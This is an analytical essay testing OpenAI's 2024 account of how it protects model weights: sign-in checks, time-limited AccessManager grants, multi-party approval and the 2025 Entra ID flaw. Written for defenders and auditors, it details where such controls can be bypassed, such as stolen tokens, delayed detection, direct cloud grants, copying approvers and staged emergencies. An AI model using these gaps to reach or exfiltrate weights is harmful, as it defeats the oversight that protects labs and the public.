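# OpenAI's June 2024 account of securing its research infrastructure and model weights

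## What OpenAI published in June 2024 and how its claims can be tested

On 5 June 2024 OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a short account of how it protects the computers on which it trains its models. It covers the sign-in system, permissions, network rules and storage that restrict access to the company's unreleased models. The account is credited to OpenAI and lists nine contributors: Filipe Almeida, Tal Broda, William Butler, Kevin Button, Rory Carmichael, Fotis Chantzis, Matthew Knight, Ryan Ragona and Colin Seale. OpenAI writes that it hopes the account will help other AI labs and security professionals secure their own systems. It also mentions that it is hiring, and the page ends by inviting readers to apply for a job or a cybersecurity grant.

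The post is part engineering note and part recruitment notice, and a company doesn't have to supply evidence in either. It contains no test results, logs or auditor's letter. In the trade press article *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, McKay welcomed the post as a rare glimpse inside the company.

It begins with a threat model, which in security work means a statement of what needs protecting and from what. A longer part on architecture follows, in six numbered pieces:

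1. identity, meaning how the system knows who is signing in
2. Kubernetes, the software that runs research jobs
3. storage of passwords, keys and similar secrets
4. access management for researchers and developers
5. the automated pipelines that build and change the infrastructure
6. flexibility, where OpenAI allows for exceptions to its own rules

OpenAI's account then has a list of four protections for model weights, a section on auditing and testing, a paragraph on future controls, and the job links.

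OpenAI's threat model gives priority to unreleased model weights, whose protection it calls "paramount" because they represent core intellectual property. OpenAI also wants to protect "algorithmic secrets" (its private methods for building models) and other sensitive assets, while giving researchers enough access to the machines to do their work. Isolating the weights completely would keep them safe but make training and testing impossible, so most of the controls in the post are compromises between security and access. One gap in the threat model is that it names two bad outcomes, compromise and exfiltration (copying data out without permission), but not who might cause them. OpenAI mentions unauthorized access from inside and the takeover of employee accounts only in the later passage on access management.

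### Model weights and the machines that hold them

A language model is physically a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. OpenAI's earlier post of 3 May 2024, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes weights as sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files.

That file costs far more to make than to use. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and years of research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the computing cost at under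 half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

OpenAI has since demonstrated, with models it chose to release, that anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the company. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models whose weights anyone may download. The larger has 117 billion parameters, another word for these learned numbers, and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller needs 16 gigabytes. Neither has to contact OpenAI to work. RAND estimates that the weights of the largest models run to terabytes. One terabyte is more than twelve times what an 80-gigabyte processor holds, so a thief would need much more hardware to run such a model, but could still do so without OpenAI.

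The developer also cannot apply any of its server-side controls to a stolen copy. It cannot suspend an account or inspect records of use. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the file can train the refusals away. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before release to see how dangerous the result would be. No one can recall a leaked file, either. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

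RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that algorithmic secrets, which OpenAI's threat model includes alongside model weights, have no single digital form. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. Storage and network controls are much better suited to a weights file of several terabytes than to ideas, so a control that protects weights may not do much to protect algorithmic secrets.

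OpenAI argues that model weights are useful almost only when they are online, because customers' requests and the researchers training the next model have to reach them. Other valuable secrets can stay offline. The May post gives two examples: the master keys used to certify websites' identities, whose keepers can disconnect them from the internet permanently, and cryptocurrency "cold wallets".

Training happens in the research environment, meaning the clusters, storage and networks on which OpenAI trains and tests models, not the systems that serve customers. A cluster is a large group of servers, fitted with processors suited to AI, that share a fast network and common storage. "Cloud-hosted" means that another company supplies the machines and the lab operates them remotely. According to the post, OpenAI's research environment runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Researchers sign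 in remotely and submit programs, which engineers call workloads, and Kubernetes finds machines to run them on. These programs read weights from storage, change them and save new versions. Nearly all the protections in the post are therefore software rules about which person or program may do what.

Renting also means that more people might be able to reach the weights. In the May post, OpenAI writes that the weights must be inaccessible to unauthorized cloud engineers and data-center technicians, and to anyone who has stolen or bought those workers' access. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it does not distribute weights for its most capable models outside OpenAI and "our technology partner Microsoft".

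### Who might take them

An outside thief starts with no access and has to find a flaw in exposed software, get their own code running, and work inward. A thief who has hijacked an employee's account skips much of this because they can do whatever that employee is allowed to do. A dishonest insider, who might be an employee, a contractor or an executive, misuses legitimate access. They don't have to break in, and their behavior may look exactly like their job until they copy the weights.

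A control can work well against one of these people and be useless against another. A check that flags logins from unfamiliar countries may catch the hijacker but not the insider, who signs in from the usual desk. Permissions that expire limit what a hijacker can reach, but an insider can ask for a renewal and give a good reason. Limits on outgoing traffic apply to all of them, since each has to move the file out.

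RAND's study breaks the problem down much further, listing 38 ways of attacking in nine categories. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Picking AI's Brain*, shows that running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials count as separate categories. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A state can use several kinds of attack, such as writing its own break-in tools, stealing an engineer's password or recruiting the engineer. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by the governance research group GovAI, notes that senior US officials were warning in 2023 that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

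### The promises of 2023 and the proposals of May 2024

When OpenAI wrote the post, it had already publicly promised to protect unreleased model weights. In July 2023, it and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints them in full. Under the third, companies will treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose job requires it, and store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. They will also set up a "robust insider threat detection program", at the standard they apply to their most valuable trade secrets. This commitment applies only to models more powerful than any released at the time, and the text does not define "robust".

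Parts of the June post read like a reply. The post repeats the phrase "core intellectual property" and describes a restricted environment and a system for limiting access. It does not mention an insider threat detection program by that name.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, went looking for evidence on exactly these points. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI came first overall with 83.3%. On weight security it met two indicators of three, one for its secure research environments and one for AccessManager, the internal service through which its staff request permissions. On the insider threat program the entry is "No evidence found". (The paper gives two industry averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The whole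 gap comes from Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the higher figure, as a company that builds no frontier models, and none in the lower.)

These scores measure disclosure, so they can overstate or understate a company's security. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with AccessManager because OpenAI had described it, and nobody inspected it. A zero means that their search found no adequate document, and they note that a company may not disclose its insider detection for security reasons.

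OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), written for the Paris AI summit that February, links to the post as part of the company's progress on promises made at earlier summits. The post was written to help other engineers, so loose wording was acceptable, but its exact wording matters now that OpenAI also offers it to governments as a sign that it has kept its promises.

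The May 2024 post needs separate handling, because it is mostly about things that do not yet exist at the scale OpenAI needs. In it OpenAI proposes six measures:

1. trusted computing for AI processors, so that weights stay encrypted until they load onto an approved chip
2. guarantees that isolate networks, and that isolate each cloud customer from the others
3. better physical and operational security for data centers
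4. audit and compliance programs designed for AI
5. AI for cyber defense
6. continued research, with redundant controls on the assumption that any single one will fail

OpenAI acknowledges that success on the first of these is far from given. The May post describes some existing practice (OpenAI was already using its models to sift security data), and the June post includes some hopes. But the June post's paragraph on future controls refers readers back to the May post, so OpenAI's call for chip-level encryption in May is not evidence that its research environment had it in June 2024.

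### A test for each claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which OpenAI staff including the lead author helped write, provides a usable standard for accounts like this one. It defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. It argues that AI developers should make more such claims, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's conduct matches its principles.

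Under that idea, the post's sentences fall into four groups. A checkable claim is specific enough in mechanism and scope that one contrary fact would refute it. A claim with open scope or number names a real mechanism but omits how far it reaches or how much of it there is. For example, OpenAI writes that permissions for sensitive resources expire after "a specified period of time", which could be an hour or a year. An aim is something OpenAI wants or is looking into, such as a compliance standard for the research environment. Withheld matter is anything OpenAI says exists but declines to describe.

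These labels show how much a reader has to take on trust, not whether a statement is true. A claim may be false even if it can be checked, and OpenAI may have excellent controls that it does not disclose.

Outsiders can do a little checking from public records. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, names Access Manager and mentions making access to sensitive resources time-bound. This is fair evidence that the system exists and that OpenAI is still building it, but it doesn't show that any particular permission to read weights ever expired, and it comes from the same company as the claim. An auditor with access could check much more by reading the logs and settings and testing the system. Only staff can know some facts, such as whether the people who approve requests read them first. An auditor can interview staff about these but has to rely on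 their answers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone will never settle such matters. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and third parties have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. An audit of OpenAI's claims could therefore mean anything from reading documents that OpenAI selects to testing the systems directly.

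Three sentences from the post show the method at work. The first concerns egress, which is network traffic leaving the research environment.

> We adopt a deny-by-default egress policy

OpenAI is saying that programs inside can contact only destinations on an approved list, the allowlist, and that the network refuses all other connections. An outsider can't test this, but an auditor could do so in an afternoon by submitting an ordinary job that tries to reach an unlisted website. One successful connection would refute the claim. Because OpenAI allows for exceptions, it might answer that the connection was approved, and the auditor would then ask to see the approval.

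> For some higher-risk tasks we use gVisor

gVisor is software that puts an extra layer of isolation between a program and the machine it runs on. Here the scope is open. "Some" has no lower limit, and OpenAI does not say what makes a task higher-risk. If an auditor found a thousand risky-looking jobs running without gVisor, the sentence would survive, since those jobs might not be among the "some". Only the discovery that no such task used gVisor at all would refute it. The auditor could still learn something valuable by counting, but the count would be new information and not a test of what OpenAI wrote.

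> Details of these controls are intentionally withheld.

OpenAI doesn't describe its tools meant to detect a theft in progress. It has a good reason, since a thief who knows what sets off the alarm can avoid it, but the public is left with only a statement that the tools exist. Brundage and colleagues describe a solution already used in other industries, in which a few members of the audit team see the sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and outsiders get a summary of the conclusions.

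### What the hedges change

OpenAI qualifies the whole account in three places, and the qualifications have different effects.

OpenAI describes the post's contents as "high-level details", a phrase it used again in the 2025 update. This indicates that the account is incomplete, so a control's absence from the post is weak evidence that OpenAI lacks it. For example, the post never mentions encrypting the weights, but that isn't enough to conclude that they were unencrypted. The incompleteness is also no reason to assume that OpenAI has controls it didn't mention.

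OpenAI also describes the account as a "current snapshot" of features that will change, so every claim in the post should be read as a claim about June 2024. A contrary fact from 2026 would not show that a claim was false when OpenAI wrote it, nor do the claims give any assurance about 2026. The environment has changed since the post was published. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was raising security standards where it trains and evaluates models, because the models were becoming better at hacking, and that the work had brought great cost and delays to its research.

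OpenAI introduces its list of four protections for model weights, the asset it calls paramount, with the words "These measures may include". This hedge looks the most damaging because, read strictly, it doesn't commit the company to any of the four. But each item is written in the plain present tense, and OpenAI states some of them without any hedge earlier in the post.

| Item on the list | Stated flatly elsewhere in the post? | What the hedge still weakens |
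|---|---|---|
| More than one person must approve access to storage that holds weights | Yes, under access management | Nothing |
| Storage for weights connects by private link, and access requires sign-in and permission through Azure | Only in general terms: OpenAI uses private links extensively "where offered" | Whether the storage for weights has one |
| Outgoing traffic may reach only listed destinations | Yes, under Kubernetes | Nothing |
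| Detective controls back up the rest | In passing, as "our internal detection tools" | Little, since the details are withheld anyway |

The word "may" therefore mainly weakens the claim about the private link, a route inside the cloud provider's network that lets storage operate without exposure to the public internet. OpenAI says just before the list that its controls are "tailored", so "may" could mean that different sets of weights get different combinations of measures. Or a cautious reviewer may have added the word so that no item could count as a promise. The text doesn't make clear which explanation is right. An auditor could quickly check whether each storage account accepts connections from the public internet by looking at its cloud settings.

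## Sign-in checks and time-limited roles

Before reading model weights, a researcher must pass authentication, which establishes who they are, and authorization, which determines what they may do. OpenAI gets its authentication largely from Microsoft and built its own authorization service.

### Signing in

Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory, is Microsoft's directory service. It records a customer's accounts, checks people's credentials when they sign in, and passes their identity to other software. OpenAI says Entra ID is the basis of identity in its research environment and enables risk-based verification when a session starts, the use of authentication tokens, and the detection of anomalous logins.

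"Enables" is a weak verb here, because Entra ID enables these things for any customer with the right license, and the level of protection depends on the customer's settings. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes the current procedure, though details may have differed in June 2024. At each sign-in, the service analyzes hundreds of signals and estimates the probability that someone other than the account's owner is making the request. It then applies the customer's chosen rules, which can block the person, require a second proof of identity, make them sign in again, or let them through. A separate score for the account as a whole rises if, for example, its password appears in a leak.

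OpenAI's sentence about sign-in checks would be true of a company that blocks every suspicious login to its research systems. It would also be true of a company that runs the same rules in "report-only" mode, which logs what the rules would have done but stops nobody. An auditor could find out which is closer to OpenAI's practice by reading the rules.

Microsoft sorts risk into low, medium and high, and the customer picks the level at which each rule applies. In Microsoft's example, users have to give a second proof only when the risk is medium or high, so a thief with the right password and an ordinary-looking login would not be asked for one. Anyone who passes the second check also clears the warning without an administrator. This saves a lot of work when the person is genuine, but it also clears the warning when a thief has tricked the owner into approving the login. Microsoft has a separate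 detection for that case, which compares the location of the device asking for access with that of the device approving it.

After a successful sign-in, Entra ID issues a token, a digital pass that the person's software shows to other services so that the person doesn't have to type a password each time. Nearly every modern sign-in system works this way, so the second item on OpenAI's list is hardly a security claim. Someone who steals a valid token may be able to skip both the password and the second proof. Microsoft looks for tokens that have an unusual lifetime or come from an unfamiliar place, but acknowledges that this detection raises more false alarms than most at the low and medium risk levels. A customer that avoids these alarms by setting its rules to act only on high risk will miss some real thefts.

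The third item, detection of anomalous logins, compares a person's logins with their past behavior. One check looks for an unfamiliar network address, location, device or browser. Microsoft turns it off for at least the first five days of a new account, while the software learns the person's habits, and an account can return to this learning period after long disuse. Another check looks for two logins from places too far apart to travel between in the time. Its learning period lasts 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first, and it ignores locations that colleagues regularly use. Ignoring those locations prevents many false alarms, but it also helps a hijacker who connects from a city where the company has an office.

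Some of these checks run during the login and can stop it. Others, including the travel check, run afterwards, and Microsoft warns that their results can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. A hijacker might therefore have two days of access before anyone sees the warning, and what they can reach in that time depends on the account's permissions.

OpenAI's account mentions neither multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code or a device, nor hardware security keys, small devices that provide the strongest common form of it. A key checks that the website asking for the login is genuine, so a convincing fake page gets nothing useful. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, has since reported that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of security key, to protect its staff and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists multi-factor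 authentication among its protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI probably already used multi-factor authentication in June 2024, but neither source gives a start date.

### From a request to a role

A successful login doesn't settle which files a person may open. For that OpenAI built AccessManager, and OpenAI describes enough of it to reconstruct the sequence:

1. An employee searches AccessManager for the resource they need and requests a role that opens it. A role is a named bundle of permissions.
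2. AccessManager consults the policy for that resource, which may be strict or flexible.
3. It sends the request to the approvers whom the policy designates. For storage that contains weights, more than one person has to agree.
4. If they agree, the employee receives the role.
5. For sensitive resources, the grant expires after a set period, and the employee loses the privilege unless they renew it.

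OpenAI says that the service "federates" access decisions, meaning it spreads them among many approvers instead of sending them all to one central desk. The people who look after a dataset can usually judge better than a help desk whether a colleague needs it. But this can make policies unevenly strict, because a careless team can end up with a loose one, which OpenAI's description allows for.

Expiry is the easiest part of the claim to check, because a single AccessManager grant on weights storage with no end date would disprove it. For most other resources, an auditor would first have to ask what counts as sensitive, since model weights are the only example OpenAI gives.

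OpenAI's statement about expiring grants also covers only those made through AccessManager. OpenAI explains that weights storage checks permissions through Azure, so AccessManager presumably has to write each grant into Azure's settings. An administrator who can edit those settings directly could give a colleague access with no request, approver or end date. An auditor should therefore start with Azure's list of everyone who can read the weights and look for names that have no current grant in AccessManager.

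Even when expiry works as described, it only prevents further reads and can't remove copies that someone has already made. A job that starts under a valid grant may still be running when the grant ends, and OpenAI does not explain whether the job then loses access. OpenAI also credits these controls with reducing the risk of "employee account compromise", which is slightly inaccurate because an expiring permission makes a stolen account less useful but no harder to steal.

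### What expiry is worth

Standing access is permission that stays in force until someone removes it. Replacing it with access that expires can greatly reduce exposure. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 40 people have standing access to a set of weights. A year has 8,760 hours, so together they hold 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 person-hours of access, including nights, weekends and vacations. If each person instead gets an 8-hour grant ten times a year, when they need the weights, the total falls to 40 × 10 × 8 = 3,200 person-hours, about 0.9% of the original.

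The saving depends almost entirely on the length of the grants and the habits around renewal:

| Arrangement for 40 people (illustrative) | Person-hours a year | Share of standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 350,400 | 100% |
| Ten 8-hour grants each | 3,200 | 0.9% |
| An 8-hour grant on each of 230 working days | 73,600 | 21% |
| Ten 30-day grants each, without overlap | 288,000 | 82% |
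| 30-day grants that everyone always renews | 350,400 | 100% |

In the last row, every grant expires on schedule, so OpenAI's claim is true, but the exposure is the same as if no grant ever expired. People understandably drift toward this arrangement because losing access halfway through an experiment is disruptive, each renewal request looks just like last month's, and an approver who refuses one has to explain why.

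The 0.9% is the chance that a stolen account can already open the weights at a random moment, so it applies to a thief who breaks in, looks around and leaves. If the ten grants are evenly spaced, one begins every 36.5 days, and a thief who holds the account unnoticed for 30 days has about an 83% chance of being there during one of them. Short grants therefore work much better when combined with quick detection.

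OpenAI doesn't say how long access grants last, what rules govern renewals or how many people have access, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. They could make a rough estimate from three numbers: how many people received access to weights in a year, how long the typical grant lasted, and what share of renewal requests the approvers rejected. A rejection rate of zero would suggest that renewal is a formality.

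### GPT-4 and the choice of role

Time is only half of the exposure. The other half is how much a role opens while it lasts.

Large organizations tend to accumulate broad roles. Someone who needs one folder may not know which of several hundred roles opens it, but everyone knows the role that opens everything. Requesting too much access causes them no immediate trouble and avoids the wait for a second request if the first was too narrow. Roles also grow because adding a permission to an existing role is easier than designing a new one, and everyone who holds the role then gets that permission.

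OpenAI tries to make it easy for employees to choose narrow roles. When an employee searches for a resource in AccessManager, GPT-4, the company's leading model family in 2024, suggests roles that would grant access to it. In an invented example, an engineer who wants to read last week's test results might ask for a role that can read and change all research storage, and the model might instead suggest one that can only read test results. The grant still goes through the resource's policy. Keeping that step is sensible, since a language model that could grant access to weights by itself would give attackers a new way to steal them.

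OpenAI says that people guard against wrong suggestions when the employee makes the request and, "if the policy for the specified role requires it", when several people approve it. The employee's check works well when the suggested role grants too little access, because an engineer who can't open the folder will notice within minutes. It usually misses roles that grant too much access, which are the errors that matter for security. If the role opens the folder along with a thousand others, the engineer has no reason to complain.

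Where the policy requires approvers, they are responsible for catching the second kind. They are likely to notice a role that plainly belongs to another team. They will have more trouble with a role that grants many more permissions than its name suggests, or one that is dangerous only in combination with a role the person already has. They also can't compare the request with a narrower role that the model failed to suggest, unless they know that role exists. If nobody has created a narrow role for the folder, neither the model nor the approvers can choose one.

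OpenAI reports no results for the tool. A useful test would compare the permissions people hold with the ones they use. If GPT-4's suggestions helped, the gap between the two should have narrowed after OpenAI introduced them. Cloud systems can log which permissions people use, so the company could probably have measured the gap.

### Signs of standing access in 2026

*Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a June 2026 OpenAI job advertisement for a manager to lead its identity team, confirms that AccessManager exists. The manager's tasks include scaling the service for both people and AI agents.

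In the same advertisement, the manager's job includes replacing "broad standing privilege" with access that depends on risk, so some employees or programs at OpenAI probably still held broad, permanent permissions in mid-2026. The measures of success include "broader coverage", which suggests that some systems remained outside the scheme. The manager is also supposed to build a catalog of resources that records who owns each one and how sensitive it is. The catalog matters to the 2024 claim because OpenAI can't reliably apply a rule for "sensitive resources" to resources it hasn't listed.

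None of this shows that anyone had standing access to model weights. The team's systems cover research, engineering and internal platforms, and the leftover privileges could be in any of them. OpenAI promised expiry only for sensitive resources, so it could have kept that promise while many permanent permissions existed elsewhere. Job advertisements also often use stock phrases, and "standing privilege" is a common one in security.

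A statement from August 2026 is more directly relevant to the weights. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), under a heading about securing its research environments, OpenAI reports that it reconfigured its environment to "reduce standing privileges". Some standing privileges must therefore have existed there until that summer. They may have belonged to programs rather than people, since the changes were mainly meant to contain models that were becoming good at hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, what they gave access to, or how many, if any, remain.

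Given the two documents, time-limited access is unlikely to have covered everything in the research environment in 2024. They are consistent with good coverage of the weights, but also with gaps. OpenAI did not claim full coverage in the 2024 account, but a reader could easily infer it.

According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. If both sides are right, the weights had better protection than many of the methods behind them. That would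 be consistent with OpenAI's specific claims about weights, but less so with the promise in its threat model to protect algorithmic secrets too.

The system also has to cover more clouds and more kinds of account holder than it did. The 2024 architecture was built on Azure alone, whereas OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes tools to protect weights across Azure, Amazon's AWS and Google's GCP. Each cloud records permissions in its own way, so each adds another place where a direct grant could bypass AccessManager. The manager's advertisement calls for AI agents to have time-limited permissions for particular actions, with every action traceable and no shared credentials. It lists these controls as work still to be done, and they are stricter than anything OpenAI wrote about its human staff in 2024.

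### When the identity provider fails

The controls described so far depend on Entra ID being secure. In September 2025 a security researcher disclosed that it had contained a flaw serious enough to defeat them. Microsoft keeps each customer's directory in a separate "tenant", and the flaw would have let an outsider act as the top administrator of another customer's tenant. heise online's *Entra ID vulnerability* reports that the flaw affected every tenant in the world, while Harris (2025), in *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, reports that it affected almost all of them. The public catalog entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum, and lists it as requiring no existing privileges and no mistake by a victim.

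*One Token to rule them all* explains that such an attacker could have taken over accounts or created new ones, given them any permission in the tenant, and extended that access to Azure. At a company that protects its weights with Azure permissions, an outsider could therefore have used the same shortcut as an administrator. The attacker wouldn't have needed to request a role or get approval, and the access would have lasted until somebody noticed it.

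Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own side within days of the researcher's report in July 2025 and later added more blocks. *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants* (2025) recounts that Microsoft published a notice on 4 September and that the technical details followed on 17 September. Harris found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

OpenAI had announced a year earlier that it used Entra ID, so its directory was presumably among those exposed. It is less clear whether an attacker could then have reached the weights. OpenAI connects Entra ID to its own internal controls and restricts the network routes to the storage, so an attacker impersonating an administrator might have got past the permissions and still had no path to the files, or no way to get them out. OpenAI doesn't explain which of its internal controls would keep working if Entra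 ID wrongly approved a request.

OpenAI would not obviously have been safer building its own directory. Microsoft watches for attacks across all its customers, which no single lab can do, and it could fix this flaw for all of them at once. But OpenAI can neither fully inspect Entra ID nor repair it. It can keep AccessManager's records where an Entra ID administrator cannot alter them, and continuously compare them with the permissions in force in Azure. This comparison would reveal an account that could read the weights without a matching approval, whether a hurried colleague or an intruder had granted the access.

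## Multi-party approval for access and for changes to the infrastructure

OpenAI requires multi-party approval (approval by more than one person) for access to model weight storage and other sensitive resources. It also requires this approval for merging code into the deployment branch, the official copy of the instructions that set up the research infrastructure.

Both rules target people who have already passed the sign-in checks. If a request needs approval from two other people, a dishonest researcher must deceive or recruit both of them, rather than just the colleague most likely to agree. Someone who has hijacked an employee's account must do the same, and also risks an approver asking the real employee about the request.

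### Two-person control in the NIST catalog

Security engineers have an older name for multi-party approval, two-person control. The standard definition comes from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. OpenAI's post doesn't claim to follow the catalog, but the catalog's definition is more precise than anything in the post. NIST last updated the catalog in August 2025, and its list of changes includes neither of the two entries most relevant to multi-party approval.

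The entry on access is AC-3(2), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*. Under this control, an organization ensures that certain privileged commands or other actions of its choosing go ahead only when two authorized people approve. NIST presents this as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. It advises organizations to consider rotating the duty, since two people who always approve actions together have more opportunity to collude. It also advises them to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

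OpenAI's wording partly matches NIST's. It calls its approvers "authorized personnel", much like NIST's authorized individuals, and "multi-party" implies at least two people. OpenAI doesn't mention collusion or rotation.

A larger difference is in what people approve. NIST's definition can apply to the dangerous action itself, every time someone performs it, whereas OpenAI's rule applies to the grant of access. After the approvers agree, the researcher can read the weights alone, as often as they like, until the grant expires. Physical two-person control is stricter. STIG Viewer's *Secure Controls Framework* describes a safe or high-security cage that opens only for two authorized people with separate cards, keys or PINs.

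This is consistent with NIST's definition, which lets each organization choose the actions it applies to, and granting access could be one of them. Two people couldn't approve every read, since training jobs read and write weights around the clock. But a lab could require a second person's approval for rarer and riskier steps, such as copying a complete set of weights to a different storage account. OpenAI doesn't say whether it requires this.

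### What "multi-party" leaves open

The phrase fits arrangements of very different strength.

| Question | Weakest arrangement that might fit the wording | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the requester count as a party? | The requester and one colleague | One careless colleague is enough |
| How many approvers are there? | Two, however valuable the resource | The best model gets no extra scrutiny |
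| Must they come from outside the requester's team? | Two teammates on the same project | They share the requester's deadline and assumptions |
| Can a manager approve a subordinate's request? | The manager and someone else who reports to that manager | The second approver doesn't want to contradict the boss |
| Do the rules bind executives? | An executive asks two subordinates for access | Refusing could harm the subordinates' careers |
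| Can emergency access skip the step? | One engineer on call opens the storage alone | A thief only has to stage an emergency |

The requester probably doesn't count as one of the approvers for access, because OpenAI lists the requester's own check of a role that GPT-4 suggests separately from the "multi-party approval step". OpenAI gives no similar hint about merging code.

The nearest evidence on whether executives also need multi-party approval is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models. Under the framework, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This establishes who makes the final decision on safeguards for deploying a model, but not whether the chief executive needs approval from two people to open a weights file. If leadership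 can also waive the access policy, requiring multi-party approval may do little to stop a dishonest executive.

People who approve access or changes also need the power to refuse. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it, and the decision-makers were under political pressure. The commentary proposes that four separate groups have to approve a risky deployment, but adds that such a rule is easy to ignore if the organization isn't committed to it. Even if OpenAI's software gives an approver a veto, they may feel unable to use it against a senior colleague.

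OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* again lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, now alongside "detailed logging", but OpenAI still hasn't said how many people must approve or whether they must be independent.

### Why independence matters more than the number of approvers

As a hypothetical example, if two approvers each pass 20% of improper requests and decide independently, both will pass an improper request 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The 20% is invented because OpenAI publishes no error rate and NIST's definition doesn't include one.

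If the second approver can see the first one's decision and copies it half the time, the second will pass a request that the first has wrongly passed with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Both therefore pass 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of improper requests, three times as many as before. If the second always copies the first, the figure returns to 20%, and the second approval only adds delay.

Adding more people doesn't help as much as one might expect:

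| Number of approvers | All decide independently | Each later approver copies the first half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.6% |

Two independent approvers do slightly better than four who partly copy other approvers' decisions. In practice, the larger group may do even worse, because each person has more reason to assume that someone else has checked.

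Approvers can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers. Suppose that 80% of improper requests are clumsy, and each approver passes only 5% of them, while the other 20% are convincing, and each approver passes 80% of those. Each approver still passes 20% of improper requests on average. But two people who decide separately will both pass 13% of them (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), and adding a third lowers this only to about 10%. A competent thief will send convincing requests, which get past two approvers 64% of the time.

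Approvers who know different things give more protection than additional approvers who know the same things. A researcher's team lead can tell whether the project needs the weights, while the engineer who maintains the storage can tell whether such a task normally requires that much access. One may notice a suspicious request that the other would approve. OpenAI spreads decisions among designated approvers, which makes such a pairing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

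Approvers can easily fall into the habit of copying when almost every request is legitimate. If an approver handles five requests a day for 230 working days a year, and one request in a thousand is improper, they see about one improper request a year. Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time and might never learn about the improper one.

A company can look for this habit in its own logs. If the second approval usually arrives within seconds of the first, the second approver probably isn't reading much. The company could also hide the first decision until the second approver has decided, which takes almost no effort, and occasionally send improper requests as a test. The tests would replace the invented 20% with a measured figure. OpenAI reports no such measurement.

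OpenAI has since designed a stricter approval process for continuing frontier runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that the company should require a structured safety document before it continues any such run. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member must look for flaws in the document, assess the risk independently and write a report, to which the training team must respond. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

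The writer of that dissenting report is explicitly required to disagree, which directly counters copying. The guidelines also name the approvers and make clear that one refusal is enough. OpenAI has done neither for access to weights, and it was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. Writing a dissent for every access request would be far too slow, but OpenAI could use one for the broadest roles or for a random sample of requests.

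### Changing the rules instead of asking for access

An employee who can't get approval to read the weights might instead try to change the settings that keep them out.

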